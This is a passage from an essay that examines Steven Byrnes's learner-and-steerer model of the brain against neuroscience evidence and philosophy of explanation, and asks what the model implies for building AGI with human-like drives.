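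Byrnes also complains that MacLean's groups make no sense either functionally or embryologically, but his own groups aren't embryological units. He puts the cerebellum with the cortex, though it develops from the hindbrain along with the pons and medulla. This is consistent if he groups regions by function alone, but he also relied on embryology when he adopted Swanson's three parts. A shared embryological origin can be evidence that regions work alike, but not proof.

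None of the three inferences about AGI depends on which part of the brain is older. The resemblance to MacLean's model does not matter, because Byrnes places the sources of compassion and fairness in the lower brain, which MacLean associated with crude urges.

### Emotion and cognition across regions

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist whose books include *The Entangled Brain*, argues that emotion and cognition depend on overlapping circuits that extend across many regions. If so, no one can divide the brain into separate regions for emotion and thought.

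In Byrnes's model, an emotion such as embarrassment involves both subsystems, because it includes a learned prediction as well as an innate reaction. He places the amygdala in the learner, even though he mentions a patient, SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. Mental illness also seems to involve both subsystems. Chen and Macosko note that the genetic risk for schizophrenia is concentrated in neurons of the cortex and striatum, while the standard drugs mostly act on signals, such as dopamine, that come from the steering regions.

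Pessoa's point is harder to answer if it applies to the boundary between learner and steerer. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from how the telencephalon is organised rather than from the brainstem. Byrnes replied that signals from the telencephalon certainly feed into the calculation of reward. He said that when a connection from the telencephalon to the brainstem does something important, the choice of which side to assign it to is "a little bit arbitrary". In the cases he had seen, he thought it made more sense to count such connections with the brainstem and hypothalamus.

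This doesn't undermine the reward argument, because it doesn't matter to a programmer which file contains the code for the reward. It is a bigger problem for someone copying a human drive, because even a perfect copy of the hypothalamus would leave out any part of the drive that lies in the connections between regions.

Electrical stimulation may help locate drives. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt shame or despair when doctors stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain, which supports Byrnes's view that these regions contribute to social emotions. But a current can also affect fibres passing through the stimulated site, so the feeling may originate elsewhere. Another patient experienced déjà vu during stimulation, and the title of that study mentions the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to the hypothalamus.

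### Learned categories in the superior colliculus

Byrnes describes the superior colliculus as the steerer's own visual system, and Marblestone calls it mostly innate. Experiments on monkeys suggest that it does much more than detect predators such as hawks. *Collicular circuits supporting the perceptual, motor and cognitive demands of ethological environments* reviews evidence that, during a task, the colliculus can trigger an eye movement that serves the animal's goal instead of one toward a conspicuous object.

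In *Primate superior colliculus is causally engaged in abstract higher-order cognition* (2024), Peysakhovich and colleagues trained monkeys to sort visual patterns into categories without using eye movements to answer. Neurons in the colliculus represented the learned categories more strongly than neurons in the parietal cortex, and the monkeys made many more mistakes when the researchers inactivated the colliculus. So the colliculus helps make the decision, in addition to moving the eyes afterward.

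The colliculus might still get the categories from the cortex. In *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions*, Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues (2026) recorded from three regions at once while monkeys categorised moving patterns under time pressure. The categories appeared first in the frontal eye field, an area of cortex that helps direct gaze, then in the colliculus, and last in the parietal cortex. Inactivating the frontal eye field made the monkeys worse at the task.

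One would expect this order if the cortex learned the categories and passed them on, but the order doesn't prove that, because a region that represents a category later may still have learned it separately. To find out, researchers could check whether connections within the colliculus change during training, and whether it can still represent the categories without the cortex. If the colliculus learns arbitrary categories by itself, Byrnes will have to move part of it to the Learning Subsystem. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus*, also found neurons there that represented an option's value regardless of what else was available. Such signals are less of a problem for Byrnes, because his model already has the brainstem using information about value.

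A different experiment is evidence against the steerer having its own visual system. The retina sends fibres directly to the colliculus, but in primates the colliculus also receives visual signals through the thalamus and the visual cortex. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) temporarily inactivated the relay in the thalamus while recording from the colliculus of macaques (*Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*). The neurons almost stopped responding to visual stimuli, including stimuli chosen to reveal any direct input from the retina. They still fired when the animals moved their eyes, so the inactivation hadn't shut the whole colliculus down.

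In these monkeys, most of the visual input to the colliculus seems to come through the learner. Byrnes's argument for two visual systems could still hold if the early visual cortex passes on a fairly predictable map of the scene, which innate detectors in the colliculus could use. But the detectors would then need usable signals from the visual cortex, which fits poorly with the idea that the cortex starts out useless. Alternatively, the direct route from the retina may matter more in infancy. Blumberg and Adolph report that some of the connections the visual cortex needs to influence eye movements don't develop in humans until after four months, so a newborn who turns towards a face is probably not relying on them.

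The colliculus experiments matter most for copying human social drives. Byrnes's hypothesis about compassion begins with crude face detectors in the brainstem. If those detectors depend on the visual cortex in adult primates, researchers will have to study the two together, and mice may be a poor model. The experiments hardly affect the difficulty forecast, because a colliculus that learns could use an algorithm as simple as the cortex's. The reward argument doesn't depend on the steerer having its own visual system, and a predictable map of light and dark in the visual cortex wouldn't give a reward function access to concepts such as curing Alzheimer's disease.

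### Flies and birds

Other animals have learners made of different tissue. In fruit flies, which have no cortex, Byrnes and Marblestone assign the learner's role to the mushroom body. Birds lack a six-layered neocortex but have a pallium, the structure that became the cortex in mammals. In 2020 Byrnes described the bird and lizard pallium as functionally equivalent to the neocortex. The telencephalon makes up 77 per cent of the brain in certain parrots, nearly as much as in chimpanzees, compared with 51 per cent in chickens. If Byrnes is right that flexible intelligence requires a large learner, that learner apparently doesn't need six layers.

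These comparisons suggest that the same role can have more than one physical form, as one would expect from Marr's scheme. How strongly they support the model depends on evolutionary history. Byrnes suspects that the mushroom body and the cortex descend from one structure in an ancestor that lived about 700 million years ago. If so, flies and humans are not independent cases, because both may have inherited a division that evolved once. The case for the division is stronger if the two structures evolved separately, because the division then evolved twice. The cerebellum may be another example of a learner made of different tissue, in the same brain as the human cortex.

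Showing that a structure learns is also easier than showing that it learns from scratch. The random wiring of the fly's Kenyon cells is good evidence of learning from scratch, but the size of a parrot's telencephalon is no evidence of what its connections contain at hatching. Neither fact shows that innate signals from elsewhere in the brain supply all the animal's aims.

The comparison makes it more plausible that an AGI could have a learner and a steerer in silicon, since their roles don't seem to require a particular tissue. But flies, parrots and people all had to grow their brains from a small genome. A programmer doesn't face that limit, so this division being common to animals doesn't show that every capable machine will need it.

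## Whether a functional division needs an anatomical one

Byrnes could answer most of the anatomical objections by saying that his division is only functional. Even if the superior colliculus learns categories, or part of the pallidum is on the wrong side of his map, the brain can still have a learner and a steerer. He revised the map in 2024 without changing what he infers about AGI. Marr's view that the levels are only loosely coupled seems to allow this answer.

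However, anyone who denies that facts about brain regions can count against the model also has to stop counting them in its favour. Supporters of the model cite the random wiring of granule cells, the small number of cell types in the cortex and the late start of the motor cortex as evidence for it. But finding few cell types in the cortex can make the model more likely only if finding many would have made it less likely.

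### Are functional explanations unfinished?

Philosophers disagree about whether psychologists can explain an ability without finding the parts of the brain responsible for it. A functional analysis explains an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones. For example, it might break down a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. A mechanistic explanation identifies the physical parts that produce the ability and how they are organised.

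In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is just an incomplete mechanistic explanation, which leaves out some of a mechanism's structure and becomes complete once someone fills it in. Piccinini had summarised the idea in a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reconstructs their reasoning. Activities and the things that carry them out depend on each other. Comparing, for example, requires something that compares. A description that lists only the activities is therefore incomplete. Craver adds that many different box-and-arrow diagrams can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. He argues that unless the boxes match real components, a diagram shows at most how a brain might do something. On this view, "learner" and "steerer" are only labels in a diagram until someone identifies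 the parts of the brain they correspond to.

Weiskopf (2011) replies in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that a good model can have components that match no single part of the brain. One of his examples is JIM, a program by Hummel and Biederman that recognises objects by breaking them down into simple solids such as blocks and cones. JIM keeps track of which features belong together by making the units that represent them fire at the same moment. Its designers achieved this by adding links that carry signals infinitely fast. They knew that no brain contains such links, but distant brain regions do seem to synchronise their activity somehow.

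Weiskopf also describes ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. Its "attentional gates" can give more weight to colour in one task and to shape in another. Attention does have this effect on people, but it need not happen in any particular place in the brain.

According to Weiskopf, psychologists can still test such models against behaviour. Like people, JIM recognises an object well when its size changes or it appears in mirror image, but does worse when the picture is rotated. A commenter on Piccinini's post gives the older example of Newell and Simon, who predicted with around 90 per cent accuracy how people would solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and used no facts about the brain.

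Zednik answers Weiskopf's first example well in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*. A model with infinitely fast links may help researchers understand what synchrony contributes, but it is unlikely to predict exact reaction times. As researchers demand more detail, they tend to replace such fictions with more realistic ones. The answer works less well for attention, because a model of an attentional gate could be accurate in every detail even if the gate corresponds to activity spread across much of the brain.

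Piccinini and Craver disagree with Weiskopf about what counts as a part of a mechanism, but neither side thinks that a functional claim requires one brain region for each box in the model. Piccinini and Craver count any set of structural properties as a part if researchers can reliably detect it, so a part need not have a neat location. Weiskopf objects that if parts can be spread over the whole cortex, it is no longer clear what makes something a mechanism.

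In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis separates two of Piccinini and Craver's claims. The first is that functional and mechanistic explanations are one kind of explanation, and the second is that functional analyses are unsatisfactory. Byrnes could accept the first. He would have a problem only if his account explained nothing until someone found the corresponding parts of the brain.

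Rumana defends Piccinini and Craver's argument for full explanations of a single event, but concedes that it fails for general patterns and for questions about why one thing happened rather than another. Rumana's example, taken from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, is a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. If people stopped checking when they found a match, a list of six numbers would take 3.5 comparisons on average when the test number was there and six when it wasn't, so they would answer "yes" faster than "no". The two answers took equally long, which suggests that people checked the whole list every time. Checking the whole list explains why "yes" answers weren't faster, and the explanation doesn't mention the brain.

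The reward argument relies on the same kind of comparison. If programmers reverse AlphaZero's reward, it learns to lose rather than win, and the reversal explains the difference whatever chip the program runs on. Rumana's concession therefore protects the reward argument, but not the proposal to copy human social drives, because a programmer copying a circuit needs to know much more than why it has one effect rather than another.

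### Two ways to value a lever press

Neuroscientists have already tried to match two kinds of learning to two places in the brain. Model-free learning stores a single value for each action, usually learned by the temporal-difference rule, but not what the action leads to. Model-based learning stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value from its predicted consequences.

The two methods lead to different behavior when a reward loses its value. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for a food pellet and then fetch the pellet from a tray. Both methods give the lever press a value of 1. The experimenter then feeds the rat pellets until it no longer wants them, and tests whether it still presses the lever. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new about the pellets. A rat that looks ahead works out that pressing leads to a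 pellet now worth 0, so it stops. A rat that relies on a stored value keeps pressing, because that value is still 1.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food. After moderate training, they pressed much less once the food had lost its value. After long training with one lever and one food, they kept pressing out of habit. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum (the upper, outer part of the striatum) learned the task fairly normally but didn't form the habit. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept pressing for the devalued food even after moderate training.

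Daw, Niv and Dayan explained these results with two learners that work in parallel, a model-based one that they called prefrontal and a model-free one in the dorsolateral striatum. The learner with the more certain estimate of an action's value supplies that value. The model-based learner looks ahead, which makes better use of limited experience but adds some error at each step. Looking up the model-free learner's stored values adds almost no error, though they take more experience to get right. This explains why habits appear only after long training. It also explains why, even after long training, rats in one experiment went to the food tray less often once the food had lost its value, since the tray is only one step from the food. That result is weaker evidence, because the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

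The anatomical division was less neat than the systems' names suggested. Daw, Niv and Dayan wrote that their "prefrontal" system probably included other regions, perhaps some of the striatum. They assumed the learners were strictly separate only to keep their hypothesis simple.

*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) tested the separation in 17 people. On each of 201 trials, a person chose between two symbols, then made a second choice that could win money. Each symbol usually led to its own second choice, but 30 per cent of the time it led to the other symbol's.

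Suppose symbol A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and symbol B does the reverse. Someone picks A, gets the blue screen, and wins. A model-free learner will be more likely to pick A again, because A was followed by a win. A model-based learner will lean towards B, because B leads to the blue screen more often. If the win raises the blue screen's value by 0.1, the model-based learner's value for A rises by 0.03 and its value for B by 0.07.

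People's choices reflected a mix of model-free and model-based values, with median weights of 61 and 39 per cent. Daw, Gershman and colleagues then examined brain scans of the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, where activity was known to follow prediction errors. If a separate model-free learner produced those errors, they should not have depended on whether a route was usual or unusual. Instead, the activity reflected both kinds of value, and it was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. The researchers concluded that this challenged the idea of a separate model-free learner.

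The scans don't prove that a single learner does both jobs. A scanner averages over many neurons, so it could fail to distinguish two separate groups of cells mixed together in the same region. The ventral striatum is also not the part that researchers had damaged in the rats. In a simpler analysis of activity at the start of each trial, the model-based effect wasn't significant on average, although it was again larger in people whose choices were more model-based.

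Evidence still supports part of the anatomical division. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) describes opposite effects of damage to two neighbouring parts of the striatum. Rats with damage to the inner part can't adjust when a reward changes value, while rats with damage to the outer part go on adjusting even after long training. Both parts are in the striatum, so the difference isn't between a cortex that looks ahead and a striatum that stores habits.

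The same paper offers a third algorithm, which blurs the functional division too. The algorithm stores which situations tend to follow each situation and combines this with their current values. It can learn by a temporal-difference rule, yet it adjusts immediately when food loses its value. The rats may therefore not have been looking ahead. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) reports that people use their knowledge of a task to revise values they have already stored, so the two kinds of learning may not be independent even where both exist.

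Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, criticise the whole two-way division. They think researchers have been too confident in treating two algorithms as two processes in the mind, and they want to study the various components of learning and decision-making instead. For example, a person might repeat a winning choice because its stored value has gone up or because they remember winning, and a test with only two categories could count both as model-free.

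The distinction between two ways of working out a value survived, and Daw, Gershman and colleagues needed it to interpret their scans. The ideas that each way has its own independent learner and that there are only two ways held up less well. The effects of damage to different brain areas had been a major reason to believe in separate learners, so doubts about whether the two ways depend on different areas weakened the case for separate learners too.

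This precedent shows that a functional division can lose much of its support when the anatomy turns out to be mixed. It isn't direct evidence against Byrnes, because he puts both the cortex and the striatum in the Learning Subsystem, and because both algorithms need a reward from somewhere.

### Content and evidence

An anatomical discovery can weaken the evidence for a functional claim without contradicting the claim. The steering claim, for example, isn't about the superior colliculus, but Byrnes uses the brain's two visual systems as evidence that innate reactions need their own detectors, outside the learner. Katz and colleagues found that the colliculus of macaques almost stopped responding to visual stimuli without input through the thalamus. This weakens Byrnes's evidence, though the steering claim could still be true.

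If the claim about the brain is false, the reward argument is weakened least, because the brain is mainly an example in it. The difficulty forecast and the proposal to copy human social drives both depend on the claim being true.

### The missing demonstration

Jan accused Byrnes of never demonstrating that his abstract system can do what a mind does. Jan also described how a neuroscientist can instead start with what is in the brain, work out how the parts interact, and show that they are enough to produce a mind.

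If Byrnes says that his claim is only functional, he can no longer use anatomy to support it, and he has even more need to demonstrate that the systems he proposes would work, which he hasn't yet done. Weiskopf's defence of models that don't assign functions to brain locations won't help him, because Weiskopf's examples are programs that researchers have run and compared with people. *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* likewise holds that a cognitive model explains an ability only if the systems in it could really produce that ability. Byrnes has explained many psychological facts in words, but it is much easier to fit a verbal account to the facts than to write a program that reproduces them.

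Existing AI systems provide parts of the demonstration. AlphaZero started from random parameters and became superhuman at chess, steered by a very short reward function. Language models also start from random parameters and learn a very wide range of abilities, but they get many of their habits by imitating people, so they are poor evidence for steering. Neither shows that a learner with human-like innate rewards would develop human motives, which is what matters most for copying human social drives.

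Even a complete demonstration would show only that a mind could work this way. Researchers would still need evidence from behaviour or the brain to show that human minds do.

### Altering one part while the other keeps working

According to Craver, a component is real if it has stable properties, researchers can detect it in several independent ways and manipulate it, and it exists in normal conditions. Weiskopf points out that attention meets all these conditions, although it may have no single location. If both are right, researchers can show that a component is real by intervening on it, even if they can't mark its boundaries in the brain.

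This suggests a reading of Byrnes's claim that is stronger than "only functional" but doesn't depend on his map. Sternberg proposed that two parts of a process are separate if each can be changed without changing the other, a property he called separate modifiability. In his memory task, the parts might be reading the test number and checking it against the list. Suppose blurring the number makes people 50 milliseconds slower, whether the list has two numbers or six. Then blurring seems to affect only the reading. If it slowed them by 50 milliseconds with two numbers and 150 with six, it would be slowing each comparison. We could draw either conclusion without knowing where the brain does the reading or the checking.

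*Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* similarly draws boundaries by how strongly components interact rather than by how close together they are.

For Byrnes's model, the claim is that researchers could change what an animal finds innately rewarding without changing what it knows or how it learns, and could change how it learns without changing what it finds innately rewarding. This separation isn't quite enough for steering, because the heart and the liver are separate in the same sense and neither steers the other. Changing the rewards must also change what the animal goes on to pursue.

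The experiments with rats and levers already provide some evidence. Feeding a rat until it is full makes food less rewarding. A moderately trained rat then presses the lever less, although it has had no chance to learn that pressing is now pointless. It seems to have kept its knowledge of what the lever does and combined it with the new value of food. Some experimenters instead pair the food with illness, but this is a less clean test because the rat learns something from being ill.

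Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum lose one way of learning, but they still work for food when they want it and stop when they don't. So for food, at least, innate rewards and learning seem separate enough for the division to be useful.

Such tests need care because the two parts affect each other. In Byrnes's model, the steerer can change the learner's learning rate, and it often copies the learner's predictions. Researchers would therefore have to change the innate rule instead of the whole reward signal, and test the animal before it learns anything new. Even then, the results may be hard to interpret. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that raising people's dopamine levels made their choices more model-based. If the weights on model-based and model-free choice have to add up to 100 per cent, this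 result could mean that the drug strengthened model-based choice or that it weakened model-free choice.

This claim could turn out to be false, unlike one that is "only functional". It would be in doubt if precise changes to several innate drives each also damaged what the animals knew or their ability to learn, or if changing an animal's cortex immediately changed which tastes it innately liked. One such result wouldn't settle the matter, because a drug or a lesion can easily affect two separate things at once. The steering part of the claim would be wrong if researchers reversed an animal's innate rewards from early in life and it still grew up to want the usual things.

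The same test works for machines. AlphaZero passes because programmers can reverse its reward without changing its learning algorithm. A language model in its first stage of training fails because it learns what people know and what they want from the same text. Later training with rewards can change its aims more selectively. The reward argument applies most fully to machines that pass, because the danger is a learner that stays competent when its aims are wrong.

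Passing the test would provide little support for the difficulty forecast, since a learner can be separate from its rewards and still be full of innate content that engineers would have to copy. For human social drives, however, the test is essential. A rat's hunger may be separate from what it knows about levers, but compassion depends on recognising that someone else is in pain. If researchers could never change how much a person cares about others without also changing how that person understands them, programmers would have no separate drive to copy.
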